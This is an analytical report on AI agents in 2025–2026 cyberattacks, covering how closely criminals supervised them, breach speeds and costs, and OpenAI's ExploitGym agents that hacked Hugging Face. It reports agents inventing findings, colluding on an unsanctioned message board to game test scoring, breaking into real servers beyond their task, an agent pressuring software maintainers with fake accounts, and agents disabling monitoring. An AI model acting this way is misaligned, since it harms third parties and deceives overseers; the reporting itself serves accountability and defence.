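In all five cases a person set the goal. People and software both helped choose the targets, and the split seems to have depended on the motive as much as on the technology. The espionage group's operators picked specific companies and government agencies, because a spy usually wants a particular organisation's secrets. Thieves are less selective about their victims. The extortionist set priorities, and Claude Code searched the internet for organisations with weak remote-access devices and sorted them by country and technology. The Cairn operator supplied a list of shops that software had already checked. Only knaithe's agent went on to choose a new class of target, and it was looking for any server it could enter.

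Agents did most of the work of finding a way in. The exception is knaithe, who also attacked by hand during the same period, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers. All the breaches Unit 42 confirmed came from this manual work. The agent and knaithe attacked different products, and Unit 42 thinks the agent would have succeeded against targets with weaker settings, so these results don't show that knaithe was the better hacker. Still, knaithe spent several days attacking a government body in Malaysia by hand and left the agent to search Chinese servers more or less indiscriminately. An operator who fully trusted the agent might have given it the more valuable target.

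People had more to do when agents made mistakes. In the espionage campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check all its results. In November 2025, Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the successes recorded on the Cairn panels need checking for the same reason.

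Knaithe's agent made a different kind of mistake. When knaithe sent it a command through the messaging service Telegram, it started a file server in the operator's main directory instead of an isolated one. This exposed the whole operation to the internet, including access keys, target lists and the agent's session logs, which is how Unit 42 came to read them. Somebody paying attention might have noticed. The command also shows that knaithe was in touch with the agent at least some of the time, even though the May 7 session contains no second order.

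By 2026 some operators had handed part of the correcting to agents too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage actor who targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents monitored whether security products were detecting the actor's malware, and rebuilt the malware when it was detected. The person stepped in mainly to refine the written instructions behind these workflows, and left each attack to run.

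An operator who supervises an attack more closely does not necessarily decide what to steal. The espionage group approved each final selection of data, although Claude had already sorted the data by its value to an intelligence service. The extortionist was more closely involved in the break-ins, yet Anthropic found that Claude Code decided which data to steal. Operators can watch every step and still leave the most important choices to the model, perhaps because they have no strong preference.

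The same extortionist also delegated much of the business side to Claude. It studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. It wrote ransom notes with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, and drew up plans comparing blackmailing the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing individuals. For the novice, Claude estimated in dollars what each victim's data could bring in, and ranked the companies in a report it titled "Goldmine".

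The estimate doesn't show that anyone was paid, however. Help Net Security notes that the novice eventually obtained a list of ways to make money, including extortion and selling access, but that nothing in the logs confirms any income. The Cairn operator seems to have wanted access to exploit later, and knaithe's autonomous session never got far enough to produce anything to sell.

Criminals who earn money from stolen data still seem to run that part themselves, at least in outline. One French-speaking operator in Anthropic's September report used software to collect passwords from 1.8 million Android apps, and also ran an online shop for stolen card records. AI helped build the shop, but the shop still needed customers and someone to take their money. Finding buyers, negotiating and laundering the proceeds all involve other people, which is probably why operators have handed over less of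 this work than any other.

### What operators wrote to their agents

The five cases reveal little about the tone of the supervision or what a person does when an agent gets stuck. An August 2026 study by Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment company Cisco, helps with both. Its researchers collected prompt logs, which are records of what users typed, from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had exposed these logs by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos calls the collection "significant" and describes around ten of the operations in detail.

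Talos sorted the activity into three categories by purpose, so each category includes both close and loose supervision. Some people used AI as a software engineer for malicious projects, some used it to expand criminal campaigns, and others used it to look for vulnerabilities, in many cases to earn bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reporting them.

One Chinese-speaking operator wanted to watch live-camera services without an account. Across two very long sessions, the AI performed more than 4,200 actions, most of them commands. The operator supplied the goal, some login details and an occasional hint, and frequently typed encouragement. A coding assistant usually stops when the task appears finished or it runs out of approaches to try, and any short message, encouraging or not, starts it working again. The AI found recordings it could open without an account, some of them almost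 a day long. Its later attempt to take over a server failed.

The operator stayed nearby and kept the agent going but did little of the technical work, which is as close to babysitting as anything in the study.

The operator of a bulk-mail platform corrected the AI more. This person knew the email business well but was a weak programmer. They often stated only the result they wanted, sometimes in three words, and expected the AI to inspect the server, choose a method, make the changes and check them. But they read the results with some care. When a report showed that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived, they recognised that as implausible and told the AI to find the fault. The AI had caused many of the faults itself, and it spent a substantial part of the sessions repairing its earlier changes. The operator could not have made those repairs, but the AI might not have known that anything was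 wrong if the operator had not checked its results.

Other operators could only urge the AI on. In one set of conversations, a bug bounty hunter kept asking it to try harder and be more creative, without suggesting where or how to look. Talos thought such people's reports were likely to be of low value. More broadly, it found that an operator's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Experts built sophisticated systems, while novices got tools that technically worked but had few functions, and could not improve them.

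If Talos is right about skill, "babysitter" understates how much the operator's expertise matters. The novice in the OALABS case, who breached 14 companies with vague instructions, is a counterexample, at least for breaking in. Both findings could be true if skill matters less for getting into poorly protected systems than for building something lasting or profitable afterwards. The novice's logs record no income, which would fit this explanation, but one case is limited evidence.

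Supervision can also change during an operation. A Spanish-speaking operator first guided an agent through tests of small applications that run inside Telegram. After settling on a method, the operator switched the agent to an autonomous mode, in which it worked through a list of targets and wrote a report on each. In at least one case, it copied a database with more than 1,300 users. The early guidance reduced the supervision needed later, so a researcher who saw only the later stage would have concluded that the operator did almost nothing.

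A French-speaking operator approved 121 types of command in advance, which the AI could then run without asking, and gave it standing instructions on how thorough to be. Approving commands beforehand is still a human decision, but it doesn't give the operator a chance to stop a particular attack.

The most autonomous system in the study was Hephaestus, a toolkit that could run an operation from the first investigation to lasting access with no human action in between. Its makers divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents and wrote 15 playbooks for the different stages. Talos found that its operators had succeeded in a series of compromises, mostly in Southeast Asia, so unlike knaithe's agent, this system did get in while unattended. A Turkish-speaking operator wanted one AI to direct others on three servers and take high-level orders through Telegram, but Talos found no evidence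 that they ever got it working.

Talos's logs probably make supervision look closer than it usually is. They came from coding assistants, which people tend to use conversationally, and an operator who types a lot leaves more to study than one who types a single order. Cairn's panels have the opposite bias because they show the agents' work in detail but much less of what the operator was doing, so neither source can show how the typical attacker behaves.

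### Babysitter, manager or absent employer

| Case | Degree of supervision | What the person kept | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, August 2025 | Directing most steps | Priorities, direction during break-ins, dealing with victims | Manager |
| Espionage, November 2025 | Approving at checkpoints | Targets, approvals, checking results | Manager |
| Novice, June 2026 | Setting tasks and returning often | Vague requests, follow-ups, any attempt to get paid | Babysitter |
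| knaithe's agent, May 2026 | Setting a task and leaving | The initial task | Absent employer |
| Cairn operator, September 2026 | Setting a task and leaving, perhaps with hints | Target lists, brief tactics, later use of the access | Absent employer |

The espionage group is the easiest to classify. Its operators acted as managers, choosing the work, reading reports and approving the risky steps. This arrangement may also be the most common among serious attackers. When Anthropic reviewed the operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, it found that humans still set targets and reviewed the stolen data, and that the espionage group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. But Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable, so ordinary criminals may work differently.

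The extortionist was more hands-on and directed the break-ins, which the term "babysitter" leaves out, but oddly let the AI decide how much money to demand.

The term "babysitter" suits the novice better. This person was around for much of the work and kept it moving, but doesn't seem to have understood enough to manage it. Managing requires telling good work from bad, and the novice relied on Claude even to identify which of the stolen data was valuable.

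The description fits only one of knaithe's sessions. The same person attacked other targets by hand. People can change roles from one target to the next, so it would be a mistake to sort them permanently into babysitters and employers.

Fortune's subheading referred to the Cairn operator, but "babysitter" describes this person poorly. The operator prepared a list and a few lines of tactics, and there were too many projects for one person to follow closely. On the present evidence, the operator seems to have left the AI to work unattended and returned later to see which attacks had succeeded. The word would fit better if Snorre or anyone else published a record showing that the operator had given hundreds of hints.

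## How fast, how many and at what cost

Reports about AI agents often call an attack fast without making clear whether a single step was quick, a whole breach was quick, or the operator had many attacks running at the same time. A breach can be slow even when each step is quick, because an agent may need hundreds of steps and most of them may fail. An operator with slow agents can still break into many sites a day by running enough of them at once.

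### The time one step takes

The most precisely timed step comes from an extortion attack that *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) described in July. Michael Clark directs threat research at the security company Sysdig, which named the operator JadePuffer. Sysdig considers the attack the first documented case of a language model running an entire ransomware operation. In a ransomware attack, criminals typically encrypt a victim's data and demand money for the key.

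The agent got in through a server running Langflow, the same tool that knaithe's agent had looked for in May. It then moved to its real target, a production database server, and tried to create an administrator account. The login failed at 19:34:36. Twelve seconds later the agent was testing two possible explanations at once, and 31 seconds after the failure it sent new code that deleted the faulty account and rebuilt it in a different way. The new login worked 11 seconds after that.

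The agent took 31 seconds to fix a mistake in its own code, which created an account on a server where the agent already had full access to the database. The mistake was probably a blank password that the first version of the code had stored. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reports that the agent "rewrote exploit code in 31 seconds", but this was not the time it took to break in.

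Clark argues that a person would need much longer to read the error, find the cause and write 15 lines of corrected code. That seems right, though an experienced attacker with a tested script might not have made the mistake. The agent was slower in other parts of the operation, spending about eight minutes checking whether it could get from the database to the machine it ran on. It sent more than 600 pieces of code, which at 31 seconds each would take a little over five hours. But Clark also mentions sessions weeks apart and doesn't say how long the whole attack took.

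The agent made other mistakes that it didn't repair. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals, but it displayed the key only once and never saved or sent it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying. The ransom note may also have overstated the strength of the encryption. Before deleting whole databases, the agent wrote in its code that it had already backed up the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of that.

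The payment address appears in Bitcoin's developer documentation as an example, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. But it also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and the operator may have supplied it. Clark could not tell whether the address came from the model or the operator. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios that both the address and the unrecoverable data were questionable details.

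A person who read the encryption code before it ran could have noticed that it didn't save the key. The agent fixed the login much faster than a person would have, but it was reacting to a failed login, and nothing similar alerted it to the missing key.

### The time one breach takes

Radar Digital reports that successful projects in the main cluster of the Cairn campaign took slightly under 23 hours on average. That is long enough for about 2,700 steps of 31 seconds. The average measures the time to reach the goal, so it presumably includes dead ends and any time the agents spent waiting for slow servers. If the goal was lasting access, the agents may have got into the site some hours before the project ended.

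It may be fairly normal for agents to take a day when they have to find their own way in. Zeljka Zorz reported in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) that Cairn agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging application after a day of failed attempts. But both cases involve the same harness, and agents in a different one might be faster or slower.

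Agents can be much quicker when they already have a method. GreyNoise, a security company that runs sensors to attract and record attackers, followed a campaign against PaperCut, a program that organisations use to track and charge for printing. PaperCut's developer published a security advisory on August 27, 2026. Four days later, a hacker who was probably Russian-speaking started with an empty workspace and took control of the first real victim's server in just under four hours.

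Most of those four hours went on preparation. The hacker used AI to compare the vulnerable version of PaperCut with the patched one, develop an attack, look for targets and build a practice network. The hacker could reuse that work against every later victim.

After getting into a server, the hacker went on to gain control of the whole Windows network at 12 organisations, which took between five and 144 minutes. At an American high school it took seven minutes from the first entry. Elsewhere the hacker didn't follow up for several days, so the times in minutes show how fast the attack could go rather than how long a typical victim had to react.

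Axios cites another case, from the security company Sygnia, in which a lone hacker used AI to complete a cloud attack in 72 hours. The attack would normally have taken weeks, though that figure is an estimate of the time needed without AI.

### Many attacks at once

The PaperCut hacker launched the full campaign at 08:30 UTC on September 1, using hundreds of AI agents. The agents got into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. A single breach may have taken much longer, because the agents were attacking many servers in parallel.

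By the end of the first hour, they had breached 78 organisations. By 23:12 that night the total was more than 223 systems, and by the end of the next day it was at least 440, at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. If organisations and systems are counted alike, the pace fell from 78 in the first hour to about 11 an hour for the rest of September 1. They had probably breached the easiest targets first. The hacker also ran into performance problems and had to adjust how many targets the software handled at once.

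It isn't clear how much of this speed to credit to the agents. Less than 90 minutes into the first day, the hacker had a multi-threaded tool, a program that works on many targets at once. Hackers wrote such programs long before language models existed. AI probably made the attack faster to develop and somewhat better able to handle surprises, including a bug that the system found and fixed automatically.

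The agents collected login details from 280 of the 440 systems and deeper system secrets from 147, but they took over the network at only 12 victims, under 3 percent of the total. The hacker gained access faster than they used it, and GreyNoise attributes the delays after entry to "a lack of action by the adversary".

Running many attacks at once can also multiply mistakes. The hacker listed 28 countries to avoid, beginning with Russia and China. GreyNoise nevertheless counted 20 victims in eight of those countries, including nine in South Africa. It doesn't know why the agents departed from the list.

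An earlier campaign got into more devices, but it was slower and relied less on agents. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group who entered more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. These are firewalls, which control the traffic into an organisation's network. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, saw no sign that the attackers had exploited a flaw in the devices. They scanned the internet for exposed login pages and tried common passwords on devices that didn't ask for a second proof of identity.

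These attacks are better described as "assisted by AI" than "autonomous". AI wrote many of the attackers' tools and planned their attacks, but the attackers struggled when a network differed from the plan and moved on to easier targets when they met good defences. They recorded repeated failures in their own notes.

The attackers may also have had an agent system. Team Cymru, an internet-monitoring company, reports in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* that an IP address Amazon had named was running CyberStrikeAI, a freely available platform that connects AI to more than 100 security tools. Team Cymru also saw traffic between that address and a FortiGate device. These findings don't show how many of the 600 devices the platform helped the attackers enter.

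| Campaign | Unit | Number | Period | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate | Devices | More than 600 | 39 days | About 15 a day |
| PaperCut | Systems | More than 223 | First 15 hours of the full campaign | About 15 an hour |
| Cairn | Companies | More than 100 | About 21 days | About 5 a day |

The Cairn campaign was the slowest of the three but in one respect the most impressive, because its agents had to look for a way into each of more than 1,200 shopping sites. The FortiGate attackers, by contrast, relied on weak passwords, and the PaperCut hacker attacked the same program hundreds of times.

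### How many Cairn attacks ran together

Based on the published figures, the Cairn campaign was running roughly 4.6 attacks at once on average. A hundred breaches of 23 hours each add up to 2,300 hours of work, spread over the roughly 500 hours (about 21 days) that the campaign had been going when Reuters took its count. At least five attacks must therefore have been running at the same time at some point.

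That counts only the successes. The agents also spent time on about 1,100 sites where they had not succeeded, and the 23-hour average doesn't cover those attempts. The answer depends heavily on how long they lasted:

| Assumed length of a failed attempt | Total hours of work | Average number running at once |
|---|---|---|
| Failures left out | 2,300 | 4.6 |
| 5 hours | 7,800 | About 16 |
| 23 hours, the same as a success | 27,600 | About 55 |
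| 46 hours | 52,900 | About 106 |

Failed projects could be short, if the agents gave up early on sites with nothing to attack. They could also be longer than successful ones, because a project ends when it reaches its goal but may otherwise run until somebody or something stops it. An average of 55 projects would mean about four on each of the operator's 14 panels, which doesn't sound like an unusual load for a server.

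The estimate assumes that each attempted site was one project, that each breached company was one success, that 23 hours is a true average, and that all the work fell within the 500 hours. If the agents were often idle mid-project, fewer were active at any moment. But Cairn can put several agents on one project, so there may have been more agents than attacks.

### Where the $50 comes from

Fagerland estimates that the tokens cost $5,000, or about $4.17 for each of the 1,200 attempts. About 8 percent of the attempts succeeded, which gives 100 breaches at $50 each. Radar Digital reports slightly different figures from NorForge, about $5 per project and a success rate of about 10 percent, which also give $50 per breach.

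The two calculations aren't independent, because both use NorForge's estimate of token use. NorForge had no access to the agents' actual token counts and acknowledged considerable uncertainty. If the agents used twice as many tokens as it assumed, every figure except the success rates in the previous paragraph would double.

The cost per breach depends just as much on how many breaches were real. If half of the successes on the panels were mistaken, each real one cost $100. Counting only the three companies that confirmed a breach gives about $1,667, which is surely far too high but is the upper limit for a $5,000 total. The 8 percent rate could also be slightly too low, because the operator was adding more than 50 sites a day and those from the last day hadn't yet had 23 hours. Leaving them out raises the rate to almost 9 percent.

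Other reports put the cost of AI in the same general range, but they don't always count the same thing. The headline on ThreatRoundup's account of the November card thefts gives $3 a target. *広がるオープンソースAI攻撃ツール 1社あたり数十ドルの費用で高速攻撃* (2026), from the Japanese technology news site クラウド Watch, puts AI fees at some tens of dollars per targeted company. The cost per breach is higher than the cost per target when some attacks fail. If each target cost $30 and one attack in twelve succeeded, a breach would cost $360.

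Success rates also vary a lot. Mirko Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, reported that Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn against at least 19 organisations and gained access or data at 10 of them. At that rate, $30 a target would come to $57 a breach. An operator with a short list of targets may be able to choose them more carefully or try harder at each one, and "access or data" may be an easier test to meet than the goals in the October campaign.

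### Does this change the economics?

Varun Chandrasekaran told Fortune that agents' low cost "fundamentally changes the economics of exploitation". One way to test this is to ask when an attack is worth making. On average, an attacker gains if the chance of success multiplied by the value of a breach is greater than the cost of an attempt:

*p × V > c*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what one breach is worth to the attacker and *c* is the cost of one attempt. In the Cairn campaign, *p* was about one in twelve and *c* about $4.17, so *V* had to exceed the average cost per breach, about $50, for the attacker to profit.

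If a person did the work for $10 an hour and spent 23 hours on every site, each attempt would cost $230. With one success in 12 attempts, a breach would have to be worth more than $2,760 to make a profit. A sensible person would give up sooner on hopeless sites. If each failure took only two hours, one success and 11 failures would take 45 hours, and the break-even value would fall to $450. The wage and the two hours are invented, and a skilled hacker might need far less than 23 hours. But on these assumptions, a shop would be worth attacking with agents but not by hand if access to it were worth $200 to a criminal.

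This is the strongest case for Chandrasekaran's claim, because cheap attempts make small and unlikely gains worth pursuing. Conor Sherman, the chief information security officer at Sysdig, similarly told Axios that hackers will now try for targets they would once have left alone. Sysdig has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells protection against such attacks, but the arithmetic supports it.

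Agents make less difference to the simplest mass attacks and to attacks on the most valuable targets. Criminals could already use a script to try common passwords on a million devices, at almost no cost per attempt. AI helped the FortiGate attackers mainly by making up for skills they lacked. For a target worth millions of dollars, an attacker could already afford to pay people for months. Saving a few thousand dollars on such an attack matters less than whether agents raise the chance of success, and a campaign against mid-sized shops provides little evidence about that.

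So "fundamentally" seems right for the many sites in between, where no ready-made script works and the likely takings wouldn't pay for a person's time. Even there, the gain might shrink if many operators break into shops and try to sell the access, since that should lower its price and therefore *V*.

### What the $50 leaves out

The $50 covers only tokens. The operator also had to host 14 panels, which Snorre traced mainly to one provider, Cgi Global Limited. Somebody had to compile a list of shops and their traffic, and check that the shops took orders. The PaperCut hacker built target lists with Netlas.io, an internet scanning service. Operators can get some of this free, but perhaps not all.

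The operator's time is probably worth more than either. Even if the instructions took minutes to write, someone had to set up the panels, connect the models, automate the supply of tasks and deal with whatever broke.

Suppose, using invented figures, that hosting cost $300, the target lists cost $500, and the operator worked 100 hours at $20 an hour. That adds $2,800 to the $5,000 for tokens and raises the cost of each of the 100 breaches to $78. At 250 hours, the operator's time would cost as much as the tokens. The fixed costs matter less as the campaign grows, since a pipeline that can feed 1,200 sites to the agents can probably feed them 5,000.

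Turning access into money is harder to spread in this way, because much of the work comes again with each breach. Allowing for it, the break-even condition becomes:

*p × (V − m) > c + F ÷ N*

The new terms are *m* (the cost of turning one breach into money), *F* (the campaign's fixed costs) and *N* (the number of attempts). In the example above, if only one breach in ten earned anything, each one that did would have to bring in $780, before the cost of selling it.

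There is little public evidence about *V*. GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the PaperCut hacker meant to use the access or pass it on. An operator who waits, as the one behind the Cairn campaign apparently did, risks losing access if the victim learns of the breach and shuts the attacker out. GreyNoise and its partners notified PaperCut victims around the clock. In the JadePuffer case, a wrong payment address would have meant the operator earned nothing, however quickly the agent worked.

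Clark points out that an attacker who runs agents on stolen AI accounts has costs close to zero, because someone else pays for the tokens. One of the first things the JadePuffer agent did on the Langflow server was search for keys to AI services, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and DeepSeek's.

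## The attacks on OpenCode and Hugging Face

In October 2026, an intruder got into a system at OpenCode, a coding agent for software developers. Stolen access to AI models was also at stake in this attack. Forlini's Fortune article cites it and a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as further autonomous attacks. The two have little in common. Someone evidently wanted to get into OpenCode, but there is little public evidence that an AI agent carried out the attack. AI agents did carry out the Hugging Face break-in, without any person having asked them to.

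### The keys stored at OpenCode

The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) dates the intrusion to the night of October 16. OpenCode told affected users in an email, quoted in Poireault's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026), that the breached system was an old one it was about to retire. The system held keys that customers had saved in Console, an optional service for teams. A key works like a password to a paid account with an AI developer. Console stores a team's key and uses it on the members' behalf, so they can use the models without seeing the key.

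Anyone with a copy of a key can run up charges on the owner's account until the developer cancels the key. Deleting the key from Console doesn't cancel it, and a spending limit there doesn't stop a thief from sending requests directly to the developer. On October 17, OpenCode therefore told the affected customers to cancel their keys with each developer and create new ones.

Forlini wrote that the attack affected 1.4 percent of OpenCode's users, but the company's figure was 1.4 percent of Console users. OpenCode's chief executive, Jay V, said in July that it had about 13 million monthly users, 1.4 percent of whom would be 182,000 people. OpenCode hasn't said how many people use Console, but the number affected is probably much smaller. Co-founder Dax Raad said that keys saved in the ordinary OpenCode program stay on the user's computer and never reach the company.

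The $1,700 loss that Forlini mentions is a claim by one person, Preston Zeller. The Hacker News relays it along with three others. Colin Parsons reported charges of $281 from OpenAI and $168 from Anthropic, and two Reddit users reported about $400 and €200. The four people's reported losses total roughly $2,500 and €200. OpenCode has said only that the keys "may have been exposed", not that anyone copied or used them. The timing makes it likely that the charges are connected to the exposure, though keys also leak in other ways, such as when a programmer publishes code that contains one.

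### Was an AI attacking OpenCode?

According to Fortune, a hacker set an autonomous AI model to attack OpenCode. Forlini's quotation from Raad's October 18 post, "non-stop trying to attack our systems for the past 48 hours", gives the attack's duration but doesn't identify who or what was carrying it out. The Hacker News reports that the same post was about "attackers". Poireault's quotations from OpenCode's public post and email mention unauthorised access and exposed keys, but no AI agent.

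Two days without a break would be normal for agents, but also for a script or several people working in shifts. A log of the attacker changing its method after each error, like the one Sysdig had for JadePuffer, would be better evidence. Raad may well have seen similar evidence.

Most of the 48 hours probably passed after the intruder had reached the old system, since 48 hours before October 18 is October 16, the night of the intrusion. The figure therefore also doesn't measure how long it took to break in.

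OpenCode described the breach as "related to a large-scale distillation attack", but hasn't explained how the two were connected or named a suspect. Distillation means collecting huge numbers of a model's answers to train another model. Anthropic said in September that laboratories distilling its models used networks of fake accounts, some of them created with stolen keys. A distiller would therefore have a use for the keys of OpenCode's customers, as would criminals who resell keys.

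A distillation attack targets an AI model, and an ordinary script can send the questions, so the term is not evidence that an agent broke into OpenCode. OpenCode also hasn't said how the intruder got in, so it is unclear whether an agent was involved and, if so, how closely anyone supervised it.

### What OpenAI's agents did

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills on a benchmark named ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a specified software flaw to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw couldn't be used that way, which nobody had noticed. Many agents given these tasks began looking for a way to cheat.

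The most detailed public account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and the full transcripts of about 1,300 agent runs.

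OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in July | Event, according to METR |
|---|---|
| 8 | One agent starts the message board, and more than 50 others join within a few hours |
| 9 | A second agent starts to hand out work |
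| 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face login details that were exposed on the internet and posts them |
| 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon about 700 are taking part |
| 12 | Many agents' runs end, including those of the attack's main coordinators |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |

The agents were looking for clues about how OpenAI would score their tests. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce any flag without breaking into the target. But they assumed that the scoring software would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to learn more about the software from records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face.

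The agents attacked a real company to get around such a check, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had never set one up. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical report. They also accessed login details and some internal data. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13, according to *OpenAI's rogue models roamed the internet for 4 days* (Sakellariadis, Miller and Nickel, Politico, 2026). It judged that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, but not nearly as fast.

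Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed in the same Politico report that the agents had also compromised one of its customers' accounts. In September, *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that researchers had connected further attacks to the agents. METR had agreed with OpenAI to examine only the attack on Hugging Face, so its report doesn't establish how many targets there were.

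### Agents supervising agents

Other agents did much of the supervising on the message board. The agent that started the board ran low on computing budget and passed its work to a successor with more. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls this successor the "new boss". It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of all those on the board while it was active, and recipients often passed parts of the work to others. METR sampled 30 agents at random, and nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor.

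The coordinator also assigned some agents as recruiters. They persuaded agents that were almost out of budget to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information. The agents used shared commands such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other's work, but these didn't always prevent conflicts.

The successor had less control over the attack on Hugging Face than the word "boss" suggests. By July 11 its share of the assignments had fallen to about 5 percent, and other coordinators had become more active. Few agents needed an order to join. Of 533 agents already using the board, more than 90 percent quickly took part. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but gave helping the other agents as a reason to go ahead.

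This case therefore does not show a hacker supervising agents. OpenAI's staff started the agents and set them a test, but they did not choose Hugging Face as a target or ask for a break-in. They also had nothing to gain from one, whereas an operator who starts an attack and leaves still wants it to succeed.

There is also no sign that anyone at OpenAI saw the attack under way and stopped it. METR doesn't know why so many runs ended on July 12, and Hugging Face itself shut the agents out the next day. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. "Babysitter" is an especially poor word for anyone involved because the failure was one of oversight.

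The break-in supports Snorre Fagerland's claim that agents can complete a complex intrusion without human help. It gives weaker support to his claim that criminals can obtain such agents on the open market. The main model in the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never released and has since deactivated, and the company had far more computing power than most criminals. METR used about $400,000 worth of free AI credits to analyse the records, 80 times the estimated token bill for the whole September campaign.

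METR took no payment for the investigation, but OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The volume of material is a bigger problem for the exact figures. The investigators could get through it only by delegating much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable", so the counts of 1,200 and 700 are approximate. The central finding is much more certain, because OpenAI has admitted that its models carried out the attack and Hugging Face, the target, also recorded it.

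### Who answers for an agent's attack

A person chose the victims and ordered the attacks in the September campaign, so it is fairly clear who was responsible. Nobody did that in the Hugging Face attack. Lake (2026) quotes the security consultant Joseph Steinberg in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, published by Fortune on October 29. Steinberg argues that when an AI hacks, "the parties that own it should be held responsible criminally", because the owners, not the AI, receive the profits.

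Steinberg objects to treating an AI as a being that can take the blame. This is consistent with calling the attack autonomous, just as a driverless car brakes on its own but few people would suggest punishing it for a crash.

Steinberg's call for criminal charges is harder to defend in this case. US federal law on computer crime mostly covers people who intend to access a system without permission, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended to do so. Prosecutors would probably need a law that punishes recklessness with AI agents, and Steinberg might reply that lawmakers should therefore write one.

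Who counts as the owner can also be unclear. Lake describes a July test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a Claude Mythos 5 agent that couldn't solve its task within the rules. The agent tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainers to accept it. They refused, and the institute said no harm resulted. Anthropic had made the model, but the institute was running the test. If Anthropic counted as the owner, charging only the owner would leave out the institute, which was best placed to keep the agent away from other people's projects.

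Steinberg's other proposal deals with this better. He wants developers to test AI only on computers with no internet connection, and whoever runs the test would be responsible for ensuring this. The institute has since said it will run such tests offline until it has stronger controls. Offline testing would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, though it wouldn't show how an agent behaves on the internet, where many customers will use it.

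On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to the Associated Press article *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He argues that this endangers the public and makes OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

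Bonta argues that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, so the suit does not depend on anyone having ordered it. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that he called it "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices. The use of message boards since May and OpenAI's admission about early signals help his case. But signals are easier to recognise after an attack, and METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so its report can't show whether those safeguards were reasonable at the time.

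OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that since July, OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions or goals. His first point has some support, since Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. But a problem known across the industry is also easier to foresee, so his reply may help Bonta as much as OpenAI.

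Bonta also relies on OpenAI's own publications. Boone notes that Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. If developers expect their reports to become evidence against them, they may publish less. METR had a similar concern about its own investigation. It acknowledged that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. OpenAI might have to disclose such incidents anyway if a court ordered it to change its practices. The claim for profits looks harder to calculate, because OpenAI never sold the prototype model that led the attack.

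## Closed and open-weight models in attack and defence

OpenAI could shut down the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face because nobody outside the company had a copy, but anyone can download the DeepSeek model that probably carried out the September campaign, so DeepSeek can't shut it down. In the summer of 2026, people in Washington and the AI industry were arguing over whether open weights help attackers more than defenders, and both sides have since cited that year's attacks.

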